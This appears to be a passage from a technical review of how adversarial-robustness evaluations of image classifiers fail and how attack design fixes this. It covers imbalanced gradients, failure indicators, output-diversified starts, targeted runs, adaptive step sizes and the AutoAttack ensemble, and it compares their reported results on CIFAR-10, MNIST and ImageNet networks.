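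The convolutional networks appeared to retain some robustness even when the attack had an unlimited budget, so the measurement must have been wrong. Mahmood and colleagues fixed this with a loss based on the difference between the logits, which doesn't flatten out as the network becomes more confident. They know of no earlier case of gradient masking in networks without a defence.

### Imbalanced gradients

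A gradient can also be stable and of normal size but point the wrong way across most of the allowed set. An attack on the margin tries to lower the correct class's logit and raise the highest wrong one. Sometimes these goals require opposite changes to the same pixel, and the logit with the steeper slope determines which way the pixel changes. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives that name to cases where one of the two logits dominates the gradient and misdirects the attack.

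Suppose an attack can change one pixel by an amount d between −0.10 and 0.10. The logit of the wrong class is 0.5 − 8d. The logit of the correct class is 1 − 10d when d is between −0.02 and 0.02. It is 1.2 when d is below this range and 0.8 when d is above it.

| Change in brightness | Correct logit | Wrong logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| −0.02 | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
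| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 1.10 |

At the original image, brightening the pixel lowers both logits, but it lowers the correct one slightly faster. An attack on the margin therefore brightens the pixel and gets stuck at 0.02. An attack that only raises the wrong logit darkens the pixel and finds the adversarial example at −0.10.

With one pixel, a random start lies beyond the ridge at −0.02 about 40% of the time, so restarts would soon succeed. Suppose instead that the image has 3,072 colour values that all behave this way, and each logit is the average over them. A random start puts about 40% of the values beyond the ridge, and the attack moves these to −0.10, where the margin is also −0.10. The others end at 0.02, where the margin is 0.46. The final margin is then 0.4 × (−0.10) + 0.6 × 0.46, or about 0.24. For the attack to succeed, about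 82% of the values would have to start beyond the ridge. That share varies by only about one percentage point between starts, so no practical number of restarts would be enough. An attack that raises the wrong logit alone moves every value to −0.10 from any start.

Ma and colleagues turned this idea into the margin decomposition attack. In their main tests, each run has 100 steps. For the first 20, the attack follows only one of the two logits, switching to the other at each restart. For the remaining 80, it follows the full margin. Within each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks to zero. Every run begins at a random point, so successive restarts differ in both objective and starting point.

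They compared margin decomposition with heavy use of ordinary restarts on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with strongly imbalanced gradients, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. They ran PGD for 400 steps from each of 100 random starts on 1,000 randomly chosen images. They also tried a version of the iterative attack with momentum. The table shows robust accuracy. The last column comes from a version of margin decomposition that targets each wrong class in turn.

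| Training method | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 starts of 400 steps | Momentum | Margin decomposition | The same, each class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 72.5% | 70.7% | 73.3% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Feature scattering | 68.6% | 64.1% | 70.8% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.9% | 56.0% | 62.4% | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.0% | 64.1% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 37.0% |

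On the first three networks, 40,000 gradient computations per image lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, whereas margin decomposition lowered it by 20 to 27. Momentum did worse than plain PGD, probably because it accumulated gradients that pointed the wrong way. Targeting each class in turn lowered accuracy by another 5 to 8 points, so the accuracy measured with margin decomposition was still too high.

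The bottom row is odd because an attack with more steps and more starts should not leave accuracy higher than a short run does on the same images. Some of the unrounded figures, such as 73.25% for momentum, can't come from testing exactly 1,000 images, so the columns may come from different samples. This affects comparisons of a few points, but not the gap of more than 15 points between restarts and margin decomposition.

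Three of the four networks used label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class instead of all of it to the correct one. To test whether label smoothing causes the imbalance, Ma and colleagues added a strong form of it to ordinary adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.2% under PGD but went from 44.7% to 44.5% under margin decomposition, so the gain under PGD came entirely from PGD being less effective against the network trained with label smoothing.

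Most defences don't have this problem to the same degree. Margin decomposition gave a robust accuracy more than two points lower than the best single earlier attack on six of 17 adversarially trained networks, but only 0.6 points lower on the network with standard adversarial training.

The imbalance at the original image poorly predicts the size of the error. Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two logits contribute to the margin's slope with opposite signs, and group them by which logit contributes more. They add up the slopes of the margin in each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller. One network had a higher ratio than the one with sensible adversarial training, yet was about 12 points more robust under margin decomposition. The ratio describes only the original image, and the balance can change as the attack moves away from it.

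### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators, each with a remedy, so that an evaluator could tell from an attack's own record that it had failed, without first devising a better attack.

| Indicator | What sets it off | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero or the program returns an error | BPDA, or a loss computed from the logits |
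| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average within a tiny distance | Average the loss over random perturbations |
| Silent success | The last point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point of the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
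| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

For the second indicator, they draw 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 and compare the loss at each with the loss at the image. For the fourth, they use the best loss found up to each step, so oscillation late in a run doesn't set it off. If D is the result, k is 10, and B(i) is the best loss up to step i of n,

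D = |B(n) − B(n−k)| / ( max B − min B )

Suppose the best loss starts at 5.0, is down to 1.2 with ten steps left, and ends at 1.0. D is then 0.2/4.0, or 5%, so the attack needs more steps.

The first section gave the repaired results for defensive distillation, the diverse ensemble and the defence with a reject class. Pintor and colleagues repaired four more evaluations, again on 100 images each:

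| Defence | Indicators set off | Robust accuracy, original attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| A detector of adversarial examples | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
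| JPEG compression with an altered output layer | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |

None of the six remedies that Pintor and colleagues propose is a restart. Even for unconstrained failure, which they attribute to bad local minima, they recommend a different loss. They concede that this is hard to automate because the right loss depends on the defence.

Two indicators remained active for k-winners-take-all after the repair, so its 9% robust accuracy may still be an overestimate. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 random perturbations, while Tramèr and colleagues had used 20,000 to bring the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version almost to zero.

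Unconstrained failure can also be a false or exaggerated warning. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six respected defences from recent papers and found this failure in all of them, so they called the evaluations unreliable. One defence was the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, where the unconstrained attack failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss. But when Ma and colleagues tested that network with an ensemble of strong attacks, its robust accuracy was 59.5%, only 2.5 points below the result with ordinary PGD.

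The opposite error is more serious. On all four networks with strongly imbalanced gradients, PGD with an unlimited budget succeeded on every image, even though PGD at the normal budget overstated robust accuracy by at least 20 points. An attack can therefore pass this test and still be badly misdirected at the normal budget. Pintor and colleagues warn that triggering none of the six indicators doesn't prove robustness.

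### An order for the checks

Restarts multiply the compute an attack needs, so it makes sense to fix any problems in a single run before repeating it. Before running the attack, an evaluator can check on about ten images that the gradient isn't zero and that the loss is stable over tiny distances. This check takes almost no compute and can reveal shattered or stochastic gradients.

An evaluator can next check whether the attack has converged. If doubling the number of steps no longer changes the result, and the last few steps bring almost no improvement, the attack probably hasn't stopped too early, though it may still be stuck in a local optimum. Athalye and colleagues suspect this when a single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps.

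The evaluator then increases the budget. Accuracy should fall steadily to zero, because a large enough budget lets the attacker turn any image into any other. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A network without randomness gives that grey image a single label, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. A higher figure proves that the attack is missing adversarial examples. If accuracy reaches zero, the gradient isn't useless everywhere, but the four imbalanced networks show that following it may still fail to find adversarial examples at smaller budgets.

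Changing the loss can reveal errors that the budget test misses. The evaluator should try cross-entropy, the margin, and each of the margin's two logits separately. If raising the wrong logit alone works better than lowering the margin, the gradients are imbalanced. No single loss is always best. On the network with defensive distillation, Auto-PGD left 99% accuracy with cross-entropy but 0% with a loss based on the ratio of logit differences. Pintor and colleagues found the reverse on the detector in the table above, with 3% under cross-entropy and 68% under the ratio loss. If several losses agree, a fault in any one of them is less likely, though they may share a weakness.

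An evaluator can check the gradient by comparing the attack with a gradient-free one. The attack that uses gradients has more information, so it should do better. If it does worse, something is wrong with the gradient or with how the attack uses it. This warning sign appeared in the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, where adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.

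A gradient-free attack that does worse than a gradient-based one gives limited reassurance, because it may itself be weak or optimise the same misleading loss. On the network trained with adversarial interpolation, the gradient-free attack SPSA succeeded on 24.8% of images, against 27.5% for PGD. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-stage losses of margin decomposition, it succeeded on 40.3%. Random sampling didn't expose the problem either. They tested 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples.

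Restarts are useful only after that, when they can show whether the starting point still matters. If they lower accuracy, the starting point matters and the evaluator should add more restarts. If they don't, either the first run was good enough or random starts can't find the remaining adversarial examples. It helps to record how many starts succeed on each image, not just whether any did. If 100 starts break 50 images, and dozens of starts succeed on almost every one of those images, the attack has probably missed few similar images. If 20 of the 50 fall to only one start each, the attack has probably missed others like them by chance.

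The defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* shows why this step comes last. Its accuracy against PGD fell to zero as the budget grew. At the normal budget on CIFAR-10, ten times as many steps lowered robust accuracy from 54.61% to 54.55%, and ten restarts lowered it to 54.57%. Averaging the gradient over up to 100 random draws didn't strengthen the attack. An ensemble of six attacks, several using other losses, reduced accuracy to 51.0%, even though all the earlier checks had suggested that 54.6% was final.

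### Restarts on randomised models

If a model makes random choices, a restart can succeed by chance alone, as in the attack on the generative classifier in the previous section. An evaluator who keeps the worst result for each image then counts the model's chance mistakes as successful attacks.

The stochastic smoothing defence adds random noise to a network's internal features, classifies 100 noisy versions of each image and takes a majority vote. It can also reject the image if the winning class has too few votes. For images that the defence is claimed to classify correctly, the researchers estimate a 0.0045 probability of a wrong answer. If an image had that chance of error in every evaluation, the restart formula would give a 4% probability of at least one error in 10 evaluations, 36% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. An evaluator who ran 1,000 restarts with fresh noise each time could therefore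 report almost no robustness even if the attack's changes to the pixels did nothing to cause the errors.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* corrects this by using a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack. The same image then always gets the same prediction, so any drop in accuracy comes from the search. The 0.04-point drop reported above for ten restarts comes from such a test.

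If the noise is fixed, an attack may adapt to those particular draws and fail on others. The designers of the random rescaling defence attacked it using a small set of fixed patterns, and the resulting examples worked less well on new patterns. Athalye and colleagues used a stricter measure for two randomised defences, counting an example as a success only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten. By this measure, their attacks still reduced accuracy to zero for the rescaling defence and to below 10% for the defence that switches off units.

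With many restarts, an example can pass even this rule by chance. An image that the model misclassifies half the time passes ten trials in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, so 1,000 restarts would produce at least one such pass 62% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best example first and then retesting it with fresh noise.

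## Do better-chosen starting points or search rules work better than random ones?

A random start changes nearly every pixel, but it may hardly change the network's output. *Diversity can be Transferred* compared an adversarially trained network's logits at ten random starts within a budget of 8/255 around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The average distance between the logits at two starts for the same image was 0.38, compared with 6.41 for starts chosen to produce different outputs. If the logits barely change between random starts, the same wrong class usually ranks second each time, and the attack is likely to move toward it again.

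### Starts that differ in their outputs

The researchers produced the more varied starts with output-diversified initialisation, or ODI. For each restart, the attacker picks a random point within the budget and a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. The attacker then changes the image to raise the weighted sum of the logits:

x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇(w · z(x))) )

Here w is the list of weights, z(x) is the list of logits, η is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The usual attack begins after two such steps, each as long as the budget. Each restart draws new weights. For the cat photograph in the first section, weights of −0.7 for "cat", 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck" would give a starting point where the logit for "dog" has risen relative to the logit for "cat". Other weights would favour "truck" or increase the network's confidence in "cat".

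This can matter a lot in the three-class example with a ridge, where class A's boundary is 2 to the right of the image and class B's is 1 to the left, behind a ridge at −0.25. The line is again one of 784 directions. ODI moves the start to the left whenever B's weight is more than a third of A's, which happens half the time. Under the L2 norm, where ODI follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, two steps of length 2 take a typical start about 1.85 to the left. Five ODI starts have a 97% chance of finding the nearer adversarial example, whereas it takes about 13,000 random starts to have a 95% chance.

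The gains on real networks are much smaller. The researchers attacked three adversarially trained networks, with 20 starts for PGD and 10 for the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Two ODI steps take about as long as two PGD steps, so they shortened each PGD run that began with ODI by two steps to keep the computation equal.

| Dataset and budget for PGD | Accuracy under PGD, random starts | Accuracy under PGD, ODI starts | Carlini-Wagner distance, random starts | Carlini-Wagner distance, ODI starts |
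|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

On CIFAR-10, the better-chosen starting points lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points. On ImageNet, they cut the average size of the perturbations found by the Carlini-Wagner attack by 16%. They made almost no difference on MNIST.

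The researchers also tested six published defences for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Using 20 random starts instead of one lowered measured accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing those 20 starts with ODI starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points, and the second drop was larger than the first for every defence. The defence with the largest drop fell from 56.5% to 39.5%, moving it from third place to last.

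A single ODI start can be worse than a single random one. The weights are random, so they may lead towards a class that the attack can't reach within the budget, or towards greater certainty in the correct class. In the three-class example, suppose A's boundary were within the budget and B's were not. Nearly every random start would lead to A, but half the ODI starts would begin on the wrong side of the ridge. After several restarts, at least one direction usually helps, and ODI overtakes random starts. An evaluator who can run the attack only once therefore has less reason to use ODI.

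### One run for each wrong class

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, which appeared a year before ODI, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) proposed choosing the direction systematically. Their attack, MultiTargeted, aims each restart at a different wrong class t and raises z_t − z_y, the logit of that class minus the logit of the correct one. With ten classes, nine runs are enough to target each wrong class once. Any misclassification counts as a success, even into a class other than t.

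Aiming each run at a single wrong class removes a cause of local optima that random starts leave in place. The usual untargeted loss is the largest of the differences z_i − z_y. On a linear network, each difference has the same slope everywhere, so an attack that follows only one difference reaches that difference's highest value from any start. The largest of several differences is shaped like a valley, and an attack that climbs the nearer side may end up at the lower of the two tops. A random start changes only where in the valley the climb begins. In the 784-pixel example, one run aimed at A and one aimed at B are always enough to find the nearer adversarial example.

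Gowal and colleagues prove that on a linear network, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack if the allowed set is convex, as boxes and balls are. They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single input value. When an adversarial example existed, two runs on the margin, each from a random start, found one 96.2% of the time. The rate fell to 92.4% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. This may often be the case for robust networks, because fewer wrong classes are within reach.

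MultiTargeted also helped on CIFAR-10 against deep networks, which aren't linear. Each attack got 180,000 gradient computations per image. PGD used 180 random starts of 1,000 steps, with its settings tuned for each network, and MultiTargeted used 20 starts of 1,000 steps for each of the nine wrong classes. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255, PGD left 44.51% accuracy and MultiTargeted 44.05%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, PGD left 53.70% and MultiTargeted 53.07% at a budget of 0.031. In a separate test on four CIFAR-10 networks, PGD's results stagnated as the number of random starts grew.

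The choice of attack also affected a comparison between two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features. The network with the extra layers appeared more robust under PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

On MNIST, random starts did better. With 1.8 million gradient computations per image, PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the network's surface. They measured how far the logits' gradients at random points around test images shared a few common directions. The gradients varied much more on this MNIST network than on a smaller one, and the CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly. On a highly curved surface, each target has its own local optima, and MultiTargeted has only a ninth as many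 starts for each target.

The ODI paper suggests the opposite, that ODI may have gained little on MNIST because the MNIST network was less non-linear than the others. The gradient measurements make this explanation unlikely, at least close to each image, where an attack searches.

ODI's gain for PGD may come mostly from moving the starting points towards particular wrong classes. When the researchers replaced ODI's random weights with +1 for a target class and −1 for the correct class, PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.33%, compared with 44.45% with ODI. The results for MNIST and ImageNet were also slightly better with targets. But for the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, the targeted starts gave an average distance of 2.30, worse than 1.32 with ODI and 1.58 with random starts. The researchers think the targeted starts are less varied because they always move away from the correct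 class.

### Starts chosen by distance

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack minimises the distance from the original image and chooses which class to aim at again at each step. It treats every logit as linear around the current point and calculates the distance to each wrong class's boundary, as in the section on first steps. It then moves towards the closest boundary, with a slight pull towards the original image. When the attack crosses the boundary, it moves the image 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there, so it can follow the boundary to adversarial examples closer to the original.

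This choice of class solves the three-class example without restarts, but it doesn't help if the ridge comes from a hidden unit that is off at the image.

The first run begins at the original image. Later runs begin at random points half as far from the image as the best adversarial example so far, or at half the budget if there isn't one yet. Carlini and Wagner's rule puts almost every start about twice as far from the image. A closer start makes a distant ridge much harder to cross, as the 784-pixel example showed.

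*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* tests FAB with 10 and 100 starts on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, each at five budgets. The extra 90 starts lowered average robust accuracy from 46.2% to 45.5% under the L-infinity norm, from 36.4% to 35.6% under L2, and from 33.3% to 29.5% under L1. With 100 starts, PGD lowered robust accuracy to 46.1%, 44.9% and 49.5% under the same three norms. Much of FAB's lead under L1 and L2 comes from an MNIST network whose gradients gave PGD poor search directions, so these averages are weak evidence about the half-distance rule. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD did better than FAB under the L-infinity and L2 norms when each had ten starts.

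FAB saves time when an evaluator wants results at several budgets, because one run covers all of them. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five budgets, FAB took about 12,100 seconds with 100 starts, and PGD took 31,900.

A search can also start from an image that the network already misclassifies and work back towards the original. Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's decisions. They extended it in 2019, focusing on efficiency. In each step, the Boundary Attack draws a random direction, removes the part that would change the distance to the original, and adds a small move towards the original. It keeps the new image if the network still misclassifies it. For a targeted attack, the first image can be any photograph that the network puts in the target class.

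This kind of attack starts with an adversarial example, so a local optimum can only leave it with one that is farther from the original image than necessary. In the ridge example, a search that begins at 3 moves left and stops at the boundary at 2, although there is a closer boundary at −1, on the other side of the original image. A search that begins at −3 stops at that closer boundary. The choice of starting image therefore matters, just as the choice of random start does.

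The search can take a long time because the first image may be very different from the original. On an ordinary ImageNet network, random search directions gave a median L2 distance of 45.1 after 1,000 queries and 4.3 after 10,000. The distance after 10,000 queries fell to 0.57 when the ODI paper replaced the random directions with ones that change the outputs of four other networks. Both searches started from the same kind of image, so the gain came from the search rule. The new rule requires gradients from the other networks, which the original attack doesn't use.

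### Step sizes that adapt or vary

Auto-PGD, by Croce and Hein, begins with a step size of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed range of a pixel. It also gives each step some momentum from the previous one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either condition holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss
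- neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check

Whenever it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. With a budget of 8/255, the first steps are 16/255 long. If every check halves the step size, it falls to 1/255 after step 70. The long early steps explore the allowed set, and the short later ones improve the best point. Unlike a random restart, returning to that point concentrates the rest of the run on one region.

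Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on 43 networks designed to be robust under the L-infinity norm, with the same number of steps for both attacks. For PGD they tried three step sizes, each with and without momentum. The table shows average robust accuracy. The PGD figures come from the version that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

| Loss | PGD with a fixed step size | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
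| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The difference of logits ratio is the negative of the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph, with logits of 4.1, 3.6 and −2.0, it is −0.5/6.1, or about −0.08. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves this value unchanged, so scaling up a network's logits doesn't make the gradient of this loss vanish.

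The step rule lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, whereas switching from cross-entropy to one of the other losses lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5. But much of the effect of switching losses comes from a few networks. On one of them, accuracy was 89.5% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.5% with the ratio loss. That difference alone changes the average over 43 networks by about two points.

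An attack can also add randomness during the run instead of only at the start. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a new step size for every pixel in every step, uniformly between zero and twice the intended average.

Such variation can break a cycle. In the two-unit example from the section on geometry, the margin has a dip at 0.04 and a peak at 0.06. With a fixed step size of 0.015, an attack at 0.039 jumps to 0.054, where the slope sends it back to 0.039, and this repeats forever. With a random step between 0 and 0.03, each jump from 0.039 has a 30% chance of landing beyond the peak, and from there the attack reaches the adversarial examples. The effect is weaker if thousands of pixels have to cross a ridge together. The average of 3,072 random step sizes varies by only about 1%, so the search moves almost as far overall as it would with a fixed step.

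Chiang and colleagues tested the method on the networks by Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and one start, it reduced accuracy to 91.7% in runs of 100 steps, compared with 92.5% for PGD, and to 91.0% in runs of 500, compared with 91.9%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by 1.1 points more than PGD in runs of 20 steps, but by only 0.1 points more in runs of 100. This doesn't fit well with their claim, based on averages over eight trials, that the advantage on CIFAR-10 grows with the number of steps. They also found that tuning PGD's fixed step size improved its results, so some of the advantage at 20 steps probably came from a poorly chosen step size for PGD.

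### Losses that change during a run

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add a temporary term to the margin loss. In their attack, GAMA, the search maximises

−m(x′) + λ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where m is the margin, f gives the network's outputs, x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The second term rewards any change in the outputs, and its weight λ shrinks to zero during the run, so the final steps follow the margin alone. At the original image, the outputs haven't changed and the term has no slope, so it affects the search only after a first move. From then on, it reinforces whatever change in the outputs has already begun. ODI also makes the outputs change early in a run, but it picks the direction at random and ignores the margin until the attack itself starts.

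Margin decomposition, described in the previous section, also changes its loss partway through a run, but it does this by leaving out one of the margin's two logits at first. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead switch between complete losses because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which loss will fail on a given network.

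In the three-class example, switching losses can help. At the image, the margin loss leads right, towards A's more distant boundary, while cross-entropy leads left, towards B's. If the attack begins with enough cross-entropy steps to pass the ridge at −0.25, both losses then lead left to the nearer boundary. But if it switches after every step and the steps are only 0.1 long, the margin steps undo the cross-entropy steps and the search makes no progress.

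Antoniou and colleagues report that alternating losses worked better than any single loss on all 25 robust networks they tested: 15 for CIFAR-10, 6 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for ImageNet. Each attack used one start and 100 steps, so the gain didn't come from extra computation. On CIFAR-10, their attack also did better than GAMA and margin decomposition in most cases. They found that it passed through more distant points during a run, which suggests that changing the loss widens the search much as restarting does. However, one run of margin decomposition uses only one of its two opening stages, so the comparison leaves out the alternation between the two logits that makes its restarts useful.

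### Combining different attacks in AutoAttack

An evaluator can also run several different attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack on this principle, with fixed settings so that the evaluator has nothing to tune. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the ratio loss, 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes
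- a targeted version of FAB, 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes
- the gradient-free Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries

On data with more than ten classes, the targeted parts aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image.

Croce and Hein chose targets over random restarts after comparing the two for Auto-PGD. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, running the attack once against each of nine target classes gave a lower robust accuracy than running it untargeted from five random starts in 35 of 36 cases, by between half a point and 12.5 points. The targeted attack had almost twice as many runs, but this alone is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. On MNIST, the targeted attack did worse on six of nine networks, in line with the MultiTargeted results.

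AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally published figure on 48 of 49 networks without random components, and by more than ten points on 13 of them. On the remaining network, it reduced accuracy to 52.84%, compared with a published figure of 52.81%. That published figure came from PGD with 180 starts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient computations per image. AutoAttack nearly matched it with 1,900 steps of its gradient attacks and 5,000 queries.

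On 19 of 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, accuracy under targeted Auto-PGD alone was within 0.3 points of accuracy under the full ensemble. On the other six, the ensemble lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 points more, because its other attacks succeeded on images that targeted Auto-PGD had missed. On all nine MNIST networks, Square Attack, which can cross a ridge in the loss without using gradients, did at least as well as every gradient attack in the ensemble.

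### One network under many attacks

Researchers have tested most of these methods on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, at a budget of 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. The network classifies about 87% of unaltered images correctly. More than one version is public, so differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point mean little.

| Attack | Runs × steps | Robust accuracy |
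|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 × 20 | 47.04% |
| WITCHcraft | 1 × 20 | 45.92% |
| PGD | 1 × 100 | 45.29% |
| WITCHcraft | 1 × 100 | 45.20% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 | 44.75% |
| PGD | 10 × 20 | 45.21% |
| PGD, margin loss | 20 × 20 | 46.06% |
| PGD, margin loss, ODI starts | 20 × 20 | 44.45% |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | 5 × 100 | 46.03% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted ratio loss | 9 × 100 | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | 19 × 100, plus 5,000 queries | 44.04% |
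| PGD, longer runs and ODI starts | 20 × 150 | 44.00% |
| PGD, tuned | 180 × 1,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 180 × 1,000 | 44.05% |

Three pairs of attacks in the table used equal computation and differed mainly in one thing. ODI's better-chosen starts gained 1.6 points, and MultiTargeted's separate loss for each wrong class gained 0.5 points. Random step sizes gained 1.1 points in very short runs and 0.1 in longer ones.

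ODI's gain would look smaller with a better loss. The margin and ratio losses both direct the attack towards the class in second place, and each left about 46% accuracy on this network even with several random starts. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which takes every wrong class into account, left 44.75% from one start. ODI and targeted runs probably help the margin and ratio losses so much because they bring in the other classes. Using 20 ODI starts lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points more than the single cross-entropy run did, and took four times the computation.

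With enough computation, the best methods all reach about 44.0%, and even the least effective attack in the table is only three points higher. The methods differ mostly in how much computation they need. ODI reached 44.00% with 3,000 steps per image, while tuned PGD from random starts was still at 44.51% after 180,000.

On the corresponding MNIST network, the number of starts matters more. PGD left accuracy at 88.21% with 1,800 random starts of 1,000 steps each, and ODI left it at 88.13% with 1,000 starts of 1,000 steps each. AutoAttack left it at 88.50% but used a small fraction of the computation.

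### Attacks since AutoAttack

According to Antoniou and colleagues, a later ensemble called Adaptive AutoAttack recombines these ideas. It begins with ODI, but then uses earlier perturbations that caused errors to help choose the output directions, instead of choosing them purely at random. Successes on some images therefore guide the starts on others. This should help if many images share the same weak direction, but it could work less well on an image with an unusual weakness.

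The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack changes the step rule instead. Each step combines the current gradient with information from earlier ones, and Antoniou and colleagues describe the attack as stronger than Auto-PGD on many robust networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) discusses it alongside AutoAttack and lists obfuscated and imbalanced gradients among the problems that an evaluation attack must withstand.

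AutoAttack was still the usual standard in 2024. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) calls it the strongest known attack under the L-infinity norm. In its test on a network trained to have small input gradients, adding untargeted runs of FAB and of Auto-PGD with the ratio loss raised AutoAttack's success rate by only 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation.

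Such a small gain is only weak evidence that AutoAttack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples, because the added runs follow the same gradients and use closely related losses. BaB-Attack, which searches over ReLU states instead, succeeded on some images where AutoAttack had failed, though only in a set selected for its difficulty.
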